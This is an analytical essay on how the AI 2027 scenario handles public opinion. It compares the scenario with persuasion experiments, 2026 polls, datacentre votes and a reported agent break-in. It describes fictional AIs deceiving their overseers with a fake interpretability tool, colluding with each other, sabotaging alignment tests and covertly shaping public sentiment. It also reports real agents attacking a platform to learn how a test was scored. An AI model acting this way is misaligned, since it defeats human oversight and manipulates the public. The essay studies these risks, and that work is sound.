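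Public division contributes least to the vote in the race ending. Even when the American public agrees on talks with China, the President ignores it. Division matters more in the slowdown ending, because Congress can respond to a divided public by paying displaced workers without addressing the larger question.

Dependence on the public's labour makes no difference in October, because that labour is still valuable then. The effect of this dependence later on is determined by whom the AI obeys. In the race ending, a misaligned AI has the government's trust before machines replace most workers. If that AI still needed human labour in 2030, it would probably wait longer before killing people, but being useful would not give them back control. In the slowdown ending, the AI follows human orders, so it matters a great deal whether the few people giving those orders still need everyone else.

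## Scenes in which AI manages public opinion

In both endings of *AI 2027*, most of the public's hostility to AI disappears within about a year of the October 2027 leak. This is partly because life improves, but AI systems also directly try to shape public opinion, both in the ending where they follow human orders and in the one where they don't.

An AI system can weaken opposition by persuading people. It can also win their consent with real benefits, such as money or peace, which leave them less to object to. A third method is to control information channels so that people never see the evidence that would worry them. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in large experiments, but these provide much less evidence about the other two methods.

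These are the main scenes in the AI Futures Project's story, with the method that does most of the work in each:

| Date | Ending | What happens | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Race | The Oversight Committee comes to trust Agent-5 | Control of information |
| December 2027 | Race | Officials rely on Agent-5 and ignore its critics | Real benefits |
| 2028 | Race | People who lose their jobs are content | Real benefits |
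| 2028 | Race | Suspicious people relax after talking to Agent-5 | Persuasion |
| 2030 | Race | Consensus-1 gets permission to build where people live | Control of information, and money |
| May 2028 | Slowdown | Safer-4 gets secret instructions to improve feeling about AI | Persuasion |
| July to September 2028 | Slowdown | The Vice President recovers in the polls | Real benefits |
| October 2028 | Slowdown | People who lose their jobs are content | Real benefits |
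| 2029 | Slowdown | Safer-∞ calms possible dissent | Persuasion |
| 2030 | Slowdown | Protesters in China bring down the government | None of these: AI disables the state's response |

### The misaligned AI

In November 2027, Agent-5 needs to win over only the Oversight Committee. It works out what evidence would make the members stop it and prevents that evidence from appearing. It also produces evidence in its own favour, including a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test the researchers run, but it reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. Even if the members reason sensibly, they are relying on evidence that Agent-5 has chosen.

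A month later, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 themselves. It appears on video calls as a charismatic person, and almost everyone with access uses it for hours a day. Losing it would feel to them like both working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. Officials who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who do. Agent-5 also brokers favours between politicians and might blackmail an especially stubborn official if it were sure of getting away with it, but most of its influence comes from being extremely useful.

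A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, and nobody takes them seriously. Their evidence is circumstantial. For example, Agent-5's advice arguably understates the case for anything against its interests. People also remember earlier warnings about AI-assisted bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true. Agent-5's critics lose credibility mostly because nothing bad has visibly happened, whereas in the Take-off scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a smear campaign discredits the whistleblower.

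The general public gets Agent-5 only in 2028. Many people lose their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 in the government manage the change so well that people are "happy to be replaced". Tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, and politicians become unusually generous to people without work. People joke about AI safety advocates, some of whom admit they were wrong. Even the suspicious advocates often soften after long conversations with Agent-5. This is the race ending's clearest example of an AI persuading ordinary people, and it happens when almost all the news is good.

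By 2029 people without real work collect a luxurious basic income. Those who are still frightened can enjoy the new entertainment or "post angry screeds into the void". People trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery. In early 2030 Consensus-1, the AI that replaced Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, runs out of other places to build and asks for land where people live. This would once have met resistance, but trillions of dollars are at stake, and the AI has completely captured the government and the media. The AI Futures Project does not explain how the AI captured the media.

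The takeover does not depend on keeping the public content, because humans lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, before most people have used Agent-5. The AI first needs the trust of the committee and senior officials. Public goodwill later saves it from fighting for land and permits, and by then people know they would lose a fight. If real people were much harder to win over than the scenario assumes, the race ending would be less peaceful in 2028 and 2029, but the AI would probably still win.

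### The AI that follows orders

In the slowdown ending, voters still choose a president while their choice has some effect, so managing their opinions could change more.

By February 2028, Safer-3 could use a government's resources to run mass influence campaigns better than the CIA, and they would be cheaper and harder to trace. In May the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 "with instructions to improve public sentiment around AI". The AI Futures Project does not say who wrote these instructions or how the model carries them out. It might only give cheerful but accurate answers, but people who ask it whether they should worry about AI still do not know that it has been told to reassure them.

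In this ending the alignment work has apparently succeeded, and Safer-4 does what the people in charge of it want. Six months before a presidential election, they want the public to feel better about AI, so Safer-4's alignment with them doesn't stop it from managing public opinion. Safer-3 gives both main parties equal campaign help, but AI is a major issue in the campaign, and voters who feel better about AI are more likely to support the administration that developed it. The hidden instructions could therefore help the Vice President without Safer-4 ever mentioning a candidate.

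The AI Futures Project does not credit the instructions with his recovery, though. The Vice President trails badly in March because people are angry that the government seems to be hiding things, anxious about their jobs and scared of the military buildup. By September he leads by five points, which the AI Futures Project attributes to the administration releasing more information, the buildup slowing, and the United States and China making peace. His polls jump in July on news of the treaty, two months after Safer-4's release.

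These benefits are mostly real, and the treaty does prevent a war, so voters have good reason to be pleased with it. But the two countries' AIs have privately made a different bargain, in which they divide up the resources of space, and have written the public treaty as a "decoy". The same new AI enforces both agreements. Safer-4 reports all this accurately to the White House, but voters see only the decoy, so they can't judge the private bargain.

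People at the Vice President's town hall meetings ask who controls the AIs. He mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats but gives no details. His opponent wants Congress to control them, and he answers that Congress would be too slow. The public is "mostly mollified", and he wins the election easily.

In October of its slowdown ending, AI 2027 describes job losses in almost the same words as in its race ending. In both, AI manages the transition so well that people are happy to be replaced. The AI obeys a committee in the slowdown ending and is preparing to kill everyone in the race ending, yet someone who has just lost a job to it would notice very little difference. Public contentment is therefore poor evidence that an AI is safe.

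By 2029 most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones. It tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics", which the scenario does not list. The government also runs a surveillance system that some people would call dystopian, although it mostly deals with real crime. The public relations skills of Safer-∞, the constantly improving successor to Safer-4, "smooth over" much of the dissent that might otherwise follow. Some citizens do not want to ask Safer-∞ how society should develop, because it could easily talk humanity into its own vision. Others see no point in having a superintelligence without asking it the most important questions.

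In AI 2027, widespread protests for democracy break out in China in 2030. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the attempt. The protests grow into a bloodless coup, assisted by drones, and elections follow. The American and Chinese AIs have been planning this for years, so they may have helped to start the protests as well as protect them, though AI 2027 does not say so. This is the story's most successful popular movement. It succeeds because the AIs want the same outcome, whereas the Americans who protested in 2026 and 2027 had no AI support.

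### How persuasive the AI needs to be

*Superpersuasion* is the ability to change people's minds far better than the best human persuaders can. In an appendix on the subject, the AI Futures Project deliberately does not claim that a superintelligent AI could convince anyone of anything. It is not sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country. It leaves the possibility open, and points to a role-playing game in which one player, acting as an AI locked in a box, tries to talk another player into letting it out. The AI player has won some of these games and lost others.

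In the story, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, but it reacts faster than human lobbyists and gives better advice. Many important people already believe they can trust it, and they have other worries, such as the opposition party, voters, jobs and China. The project says the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

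That is believable for the Oversight Committee. Its members have already voted to continue, nothing has gone visibly wrong since, and China is only a few months behind. A competent human lobbyist could probably keep their support. But a human lobbyist could not build a convincing fake scientific instrument or personally advise most of the senior officials in Washington. Both depend on other superhuman skills, so a reader who doubts those skills will find little in the appendix to change their mind.

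The comparison with a lobbyist is also weaker for scenes that involve the whole public, since lobbyists do not usually make people happy to lose their jobs or reconcile them to surveillance. People are happy to lose their jobs mostly because of money and good administration, but smoothing over dissent in 2029 does seem to require an unusually good persuader.

### What experiments have found

AI systems can already persuade people more effectively than skilled humans can in text conversations that those people have agreed to have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their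 partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters. Among people initially opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

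In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control conversation. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that once raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI had an advantage largely because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and true claims worked about as well as false ones. People could barely tell which partners had given them more false information.

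If this explanation is right, greater intelligence may add less to persuasion than the stories suggest, because a superintelligence cannot make people read faster. But Safer-4 might find methods that today's models do not use. Current models already differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with ordinary campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Claude models the strongest and Grok the weakest.

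Most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

All these participants had agreed to a paid conversation, whereas Safer-4's users have not agreed to hear a case for AI. The closest test of their situation is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive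 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that use such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users complete one.

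Safer-4 might do better than 1 point. In spring 2028 AI is the first thing on the public's mind, so users would probably raise the subject far more often than people in 2026 raised one economic policy. Safer-4 is also much more capable than any chatbot in the experiment. But many of its users dislike AI because they or people they know have lost work, and a few well-chosen remarks in a chat may not change their minds.

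The few real campaigns that have used chatbots had trouble getting an audience. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that sent voters text messages from a chatbot. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is at most about one targeted voter in 300. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-made advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The polling evidence is weak, since polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertising.

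Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports their estimate that a chatbot costs $48–75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far from superpersuasion.

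### From an experiment to an approval rating

OpenBrain's net approval is about −20 in March 2028. Suppose that 35% of Americans approve of the company, 55% disapprove and 10% are unsure. If 10% of the public switched from disapproving to approving, each side would have 45% and net approval would be zero. The shift is 20 points because each switch removes a disapprover and adds an approver.

If half the public uses Safer-4 and only users change their minds, 20% of users have to switch. If users hold the same views as everyone else, 55% of them disapprove at first, so Safer-4 has to win over 36% of those who disapprove (20 ÷ 55). That share is higher if people who dislike AI avoid using it.

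The experimental results can be put into this calculation as if one point on a yes-or-no policy question were the same as 1% of people switching to approval:

| Assumption | Share of the public that switches | Net approval, starting from −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every user has eight weeks of covert persuasion (1 point) | 0.5% | −19 |
| Every user has one open conversation (21 points) | 10.5% | +1 |
| The same, after fading as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up | About 1.5% | About −17 |
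| Only 1.7% of the public has an open conversation | About 0.4% | About −19 |

The open conversation brings the figure to zero only if every user has one, and then only temporarily. The covert method, which is closer to Safer-4's secret instructions, barely changes it.

Even these numbers are too simple, partly because opinion polls and persuasion experiments measure different things. Someone who moves from 60 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100 has become more favourable without changing sides. An approval poll also lets people say they are unsure. Moving 1% of the public from disapproving to unsure raises net approval by one point, while moving them to approving raises it by two. If Safer-4 only made disapprovers unsure, it would have to do so for 20% of the public, or 40% of users.

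These experiments also differ in subject, because they measured views on policies and not approval of the company that made the chatbot. People may distrust an AI that defends its own maker, or they may come to like the company because they like the product. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than those whose chatbot argued against it, which hints at the second possibility. A chatbot may therefore win trust by making an interesting case, even if it is false.

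Participants in persuasion studies hear one side for 15 minutes, while voters in 2028 hear from both parties, the news and relatives who have lost their jobs. In the slowdown ending, both parties also have superhuman AI help with their speeches. Some of Safer-4's influence would cancel out, though neither party has much reason to argue against a safety net or a peace treaty.

A 20-point rise in net approval is still plausible. The administration ends an arms race that frightened people and promises an income to anyone who loses a job, which could easily change opinion more than a chatbot's tone. The experiments cast doubt on persuasion as the cause, but they did not test the effect of real benefits.

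They also tell us little about officials who talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. These officials already give it their attention, which most campaigns fail to get. Hackenburg and colleagues studied strangers, and they say it is an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. A trusted adviser who is usually right might have far more influence than a stranger in a 14-minute chat, so the 1-point result should not reassure anyone about the committee.

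Control of information may influence opinion more than eloquence does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are to each viewer. A company that supplies the leading AI can also decide which positions its models argue for, which would give it influence even if everybody had equal access to the models. In the slowdown ending, one company holds half the world's AI computing power and supplies the adviser on most people's phones. Tadepalli's evidence does not apply here, because he explicitly excludes cases where an AI controls a platform and its recommendations.

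### Whether people could defend themselves

Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them seems to help them resist it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them in earlier work. When a notice revealed the chatbot's intent to persuade, the shift in people's views was at least 2 points smaller on every issue. Merely labelling a message as AI-written has not had this effect, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Everyone already knows that Safer-4 is an AI, so it would be more useful for them to learn that it is meant to persuade them, which its makers keep secret.

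This is compatible with the results of Velez and colleagues, whose open conversation worked much better than covert remarks. Their covert chatbot argued only when the subject came up, while the open conversation was devoted to it. Having a person's full attention can make an argument more persuasive, even if the person's knowledge of its purpose weakens it somewhat.

Keeping the instructions secret also carries a political risk, because if a newspaper published them, they would look as bad as secret campaign help for one party. The scenario does not mention a leak, but one before November would remind voters why they were angry.

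Education and correction may help as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even brief teaching about AI gives some protection. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues found that AI could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories, and that later corrections reversed the increase. Instructing the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at spreading the theories. That safeguard depends on whoever writes the model's instructions, which are the problem in May 2028.

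Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the broadest case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He proposes that people use AI loyal to them, running on their own devices, to check what they read, so that they face a superhuman persuader with the help of a slightly less capable analyst. An early example is a Taiwanese app that scans messages for rumours and dangerous links. Buterin also wants a more fragmented internet, so that no single system can reach everyone.

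He admits that getting everyone to adopt such tools would be very difficult on the scenario's timetable, but argues that it may be enough to equip decision-makers such as politicians, civil servants and programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs. This fits the race ending, where Agent-5 wins over that small group before it reaches the public.

It would be difficult to find a loyal analyst in either ending of the AI Futures Project's story. In December 2027 of the race ending, people in government, the media and business are choosing from a growing range of software and small AIs that Agent-5 has designed. In the slowdown ending, the President has shut down the advanced projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic when one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else, and he concludes that governments should spread the technology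 more widely, which is the opposite of what they do in the story.

Even a capable second AI helps only if it is on the user's side. In the race ending, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing in early 2028, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans. The user also has to believe the warning. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 strongly suspects in June 2028 that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned, and American diplomats tell the Chinese government so. Chinese officials suspect a ruse. They use their own older models to run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security in China's datacentres, and the talks make no progress.

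An honest defensive AI would also find little to object to in much of what Agent-5 tells officials. Agent-5's advice on managing the economy, for example, is better than anyone else's. To be useful, the defensive AI would have to notice what Agent-5 leaves out, which is harder than checking what it says.

Still, the story contains one successful defence of the kind Buterin wants. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain uses weaker models to read everything Agent-4's copies write to each other and collect their lies. A lie detector trained on these lies helps the researchers see that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries. OpenBrain had lie detectors before the vote too, but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms.

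## The forecasts about the public compared with events in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* gives several figures for the American public that can be compared with real events. In the story, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, OpenBrain's net approval is −35 in July 2027, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem that October. Soon after publication, the AI Futures Project also defended a forecast that only 4% would name AI in 2027, which is consistent with the story if the forecast refers to the months before the leak. As of early December 2026, only the protest is due, but polls can already show whether opinion is moving towards the other figures.

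Jan Kulveit, who has written about gradual disempowerment, has bet that the whole scenario will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021. A panel will decide on the evidence up to April 2028. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so he must think his chance of winning is above eight in nine. The project complained that most of the other bets offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Public opinion would be a better subject for a bet, because people can turn against AI with or without an explosion.

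### Approval

OpenAI was already unpopular when *AI 2027* came out. The AI Futures Project put OpenAI's net approval at −24 in spring 2025 and thought it would get worse once people started losing jobs. The project was replying to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by the AI safety researcher Max Harms (2025). By the project's summary, Harms expected AI companies to have higher approval than OpenBrain has in the story, and expected the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models.

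Harms also objected to OpenBrain itself. He thought it very wrong to imagine one company with its rivals three months or more behind, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together and researchers carry ideas from one to another. The project replied that in an intelligence explosion even a short lead would become a large gap in ability. Harms's objection implies that no real company's rating with the public corresponds exactly to OpenBrain's. People angry with one company can also move to another. When OpenAI agreed to work with the American military in early 2026, Reddit posts about quitting ChatGPT got tens of thousands of upvotes, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

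Polls from 2026 indicate how the public felt about AI in general, but they don't measure OpenAI's own rating. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, 26% viewed AI positively, close to the 25% who approve of OpenBrain in the scenario in July 2027. Briefly's *AI CEOs are fear profiting*, which reprints the figure from Axios, adds that AI was less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, surveyed 8,559 people in January and found 18% optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, 39% pessimistic and 29% not sure. Optimists trailed pessimists by 21 points, but the undecided share was much larger than the 15% in the scenario's figures for OpenBrain.

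Public opinion of AI also worsened in the year after the scenario appeared. Financial Radars' *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. So far the AI Futures Project looks right about the direction, and Harms looks wrong, at least about AI as a whole.

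The project's explanation, that people would turn against AI as they lost jobs, is harder to confirm. Many people fear losing jobs they still have. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers told Gallup that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks on his motorway day and night. If this fear is enough to lower approval, approval could fall well before unemployment rises.

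AI companies have reacted to the backlash in different ways. Asked about it by a reporter, Rahul Vohra, who runs a company that makes an AI email assistant, said, "We don't really see that" (Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026)). But several chief executives of AI companies have privately said they are nervous that a movement to ban AI could form before the 2028 election, as Briefly reports. Anthropic has signed deals with consulting and software firms whose share prices had fallen because investors expected AI to replace them. Financial Radars describes these deals as a way of turning threatened workers into promoters of AI. Governments do something similar in Dean's and L Rudolf L's stories, where people who get a share of the benefits have less reason to object.

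### What people ask for

Americans agree about AI more than the public does in *AI 2027*. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Worries crossed party lines. In the story, the public is divided after the slowdown vote, and one group wants to race faster. The poll suggests that this group is a small minority of Americans.

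About a week earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. This is a fairly definite demand, and the public in the story makes none. But respondents give up nothing by supporting it in a poll, and the word "standards" is broad enough to please both people who want AI stopped and people who want a safer version of it sooner. Gilens and Page found that even majorities this large often fail to get their way.

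In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. These results suggest that job training and unemployment insurance, which the White House offers in the story, would be popular. A government that would prefer not to slow AI down could offer both, but they would not meet the public's demand for human control.

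The public and the White House also differ over China. Slightly fewer than half of adults said that competing with China was highly important. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, which is also the White House's reason in the story. In the poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. That figure probably overstates opposition to his AI policy itself, because some of those people are likely to disapprove of everything he does.

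Quinnipiac's pollsters found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This counts against Harms's other prediction, that the public would not take AI seriously. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A single poll also cannot show how many people would still be concerned if acting on it meant slower economic growth or more expensive services.

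### How much the issue weighs

Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, argued in a video that *AI 2027* underestimated how angry the public would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. The AI Futures Project stood by its 4% forecast for two reasons. It expected AI's most frightening abilities to stay secret, and it noted that few people may name a problem in response to Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem, even if it worries many. Only 1% had named climate change the month before, and the project doubted that autonomous hackers would cause more than four times as much concern.

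Events have already undermined the forecast of secrecy. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and the public learned about it within weeks, so hacking by AI agents was public knowledge before 2027.

The project's other reason has held up much better. In a Gallup survey shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, voters rated the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the most important issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In January, AI had ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. Both surveys gave respondents a list of issues, and an issue that ranks in the lower half of such a list is likely to get very few mentions in Gallup's open question.

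A figure of about 4% in 2027 is therefore believable, and might even be too high in a quiet year. The 20% after the leak would put AI alongside the economy and a war. That isn't absurd, since the war with Iran showed that a single event can raise an issue to the top of people's concerns. But it would take more than the break-in of July 2026, which had not put AI among the leading issues three months later.

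Harms was therefore partly right. Most people now say AI worries them, but they do not yet treat it as urgent when they rank it against prices, hospitals and a war.

### Protest

The protests that reporters counted in early 2026 were far smaller than the one that *AI 2027* forecasts for Washington at the end of the year. Platformer describes a march outside the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta that drew up to 500 people by the organisers' own count, a twentieth of the forecast crowd. A month before, 200 people had marched on Virginia's state capital against datacentres. About three dozen came to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco at short notice to object to its military deal, because they feared that the government would use its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

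These protests came months earlier than the one in the story, so the forecast could still prove right, but nothing close to that protest had happened in the spring. Later in the year, a small group with signs stood outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, as a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows.

Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, reported in April that hostility toward AI was starting to turn violent. The scenario's account of 2026 includes no such violence. Violence could make a movement more visible, but it also gives companies and governments a reason to treat opponents as a security problem.

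Crowd size would be a poor measure of opposition to AI in 2026, because most of the people who objected could vote on a building near their homes, which was easier than travelling to Washington.

### Votes on datacentres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict datacentre construction, by CNBC's count. Datacentre opponents won nearly all of them. Capital B, an American news outlet, reported that the industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota.

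The results fit what Gallup had found in May. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI datacentre in their area, and 48% opposed it strongly. People with strong opinions are more likely to vote on them. A datacentre is also a much easier target than an AI model because it has a specific location and somebody has to approve it.

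The 41 votes are weaker evidence than they seem against Leicht's view that companies could usually buy off a town. Campaigners put a measure on the ballot only where opposition is already organised, so the towns that accepted a company's offer never held a vote.

Paying the host town may not be enough. *AI Hits The Ballot Box*, a newsletter about the midterms, explains that the tax revenue from a datacentre may go only to the county where it stands, while everyone on the same electricity grid shares the cost of powering it. In the mid-Atlantic states there is direct evidence that demand from datacentres has helped to raise electricity prices. A company can compensate one county fairly cheaply, but compensating everyone whose bill goes up would cost far more.

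The opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Very few of these voters were trying to prevent an AI takeover. A developer could satisfy many of them by building its own clean power supply or moving to a desert. If developers did that, opposition might fade without any change in the speed of AI progress.

*AI 2027* has no equivalent of these votes. In the scenario, people protest in the capital and respond to polls, but the datacentres are built without any visible local resistance. The scenario underestimated the public in this respect. The measures succeeded because the builders needed permission to build, as they do for nuclear reactors.

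### Elections, money and law

Opponents had much less success, or at least less clear success, in national politics. Democrats won control of Congress (Economist/YouGov, 2026), but AI was probably not the main reason, given the issues that voters told Gallup mattered most to them. The AP-NORC poll found in October that few people thought either party was better at handling AI, so someone who wanted to vote against AI development had no obvious party to vote for.

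Both sides of the argument over regulation spent money on the campaign. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposed strict state regulation of AI, was starting with more than $100 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry was therefore not united against a hostile public, but the side that wanted lighter regulation started with about five times as much money. These sums don't measure how many races the money influenced.

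The new Congress takes office in January 2027, the month when OpenBrain's research begins to speed up sharply in the story. If something like the October leak happened that year, Democrats would chair the committees that issue subpoenas, so they could easily arrange hearings, and they would have a political interest in embarrassing a Republican President. But Trump has said that he does not want a slowdown, and he could veto a law to slow AI.

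States have acted before Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models that they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed three months later, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

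California's rule would have required OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, to tell state officials something about the dangers of Agent-2 or Agent-4 before a newspaper revealed them. But the company writes the summary itself and sends it to officials, not the public. OpenBrain's leaders thought the evidence against Agent-4 was circumstantial, so they might have described the risk as low.

The federal government has mostly tried to restrain the states, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote was a defeat for the companies that wanted the moratorium, and it fits the general pattern in American politics that stopping a change is easier than making one. It left the states free to regulate but added no federal regulation. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state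 AI laws in court. In the story, OpenBrain hopes that the White House will override state laws in the same way.

### The break-in of July 2026

The nearest real equivalent of the leaked memo came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

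The evidence in July 2026 was stronger than the inconclusive evidence against Agent-4, because the break-in had a victim outside the company and an outside investigator reported on it. But the danger was smaller. The agents were trying to do well on a test, while Agent-4 secretly arranges for its successor to serve its own goals. A politician could reasonably see the break-in as a serious security failure rather than an early stage of a takeover.

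Specialists disagreed about what to do. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), a digest of the reactions, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called for binding American safety rules. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, warned that later systems might copy themselves out of a company's computers or replicate on their own, and asked for faster research on alignment and the inner workings of models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, linked the break-in to escapes by Anthropic's models from their test environments and pointed out that some of the activity had gone unnoticed for days. Members of Congress also proposed bills.

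Ortutay and Sanders report that, by October, some leaders of the companies developing the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. This is an important difference from the story, in which OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping throughout 2027 and only the companies losing to them ask for regulation. The real leaders may be sincere, but a company can ask for a slowdown that applies to everyone without slowing down itself. Trump's refusal makes it easier to ask, because the companies don't have to show how much they would accept.

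The first major legal action came on 16 November, four months after the break-in, when California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In the story, the leak, the creation of the Oversight Committee and the committee's vote all happen within one month.

In *AI 2027*, the White House amends a contract, which is quicker than preparing a lawsuit, and a court will take much longer to decide this one. But the comparison is not quite fair to the real government, because the leaked memo in the scenario also reveals an AI that can help make biological weapons and do most office jobs, and a more frightening event might bring a faster response. Still, the events of 2026 suggest that the scenario was optimistic in having the federal government respond to the public within weeks.

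Whether four months is too slow depends on the pace of research. In the story, AI makes algorithmic research 1.5 to 3 times as fast in 2026 and January 2027, so OpenBrain would make 6 to 12 months of ordinary progress in four months. The agents in the lawsuit would be out of date, but a judge's order might still apply to similar models. In September 2027, when research is 50 times as fast, OpenBrain would make nearly 17 years of progress in four months, and the lawsuit would concern a system that nobody used any more.

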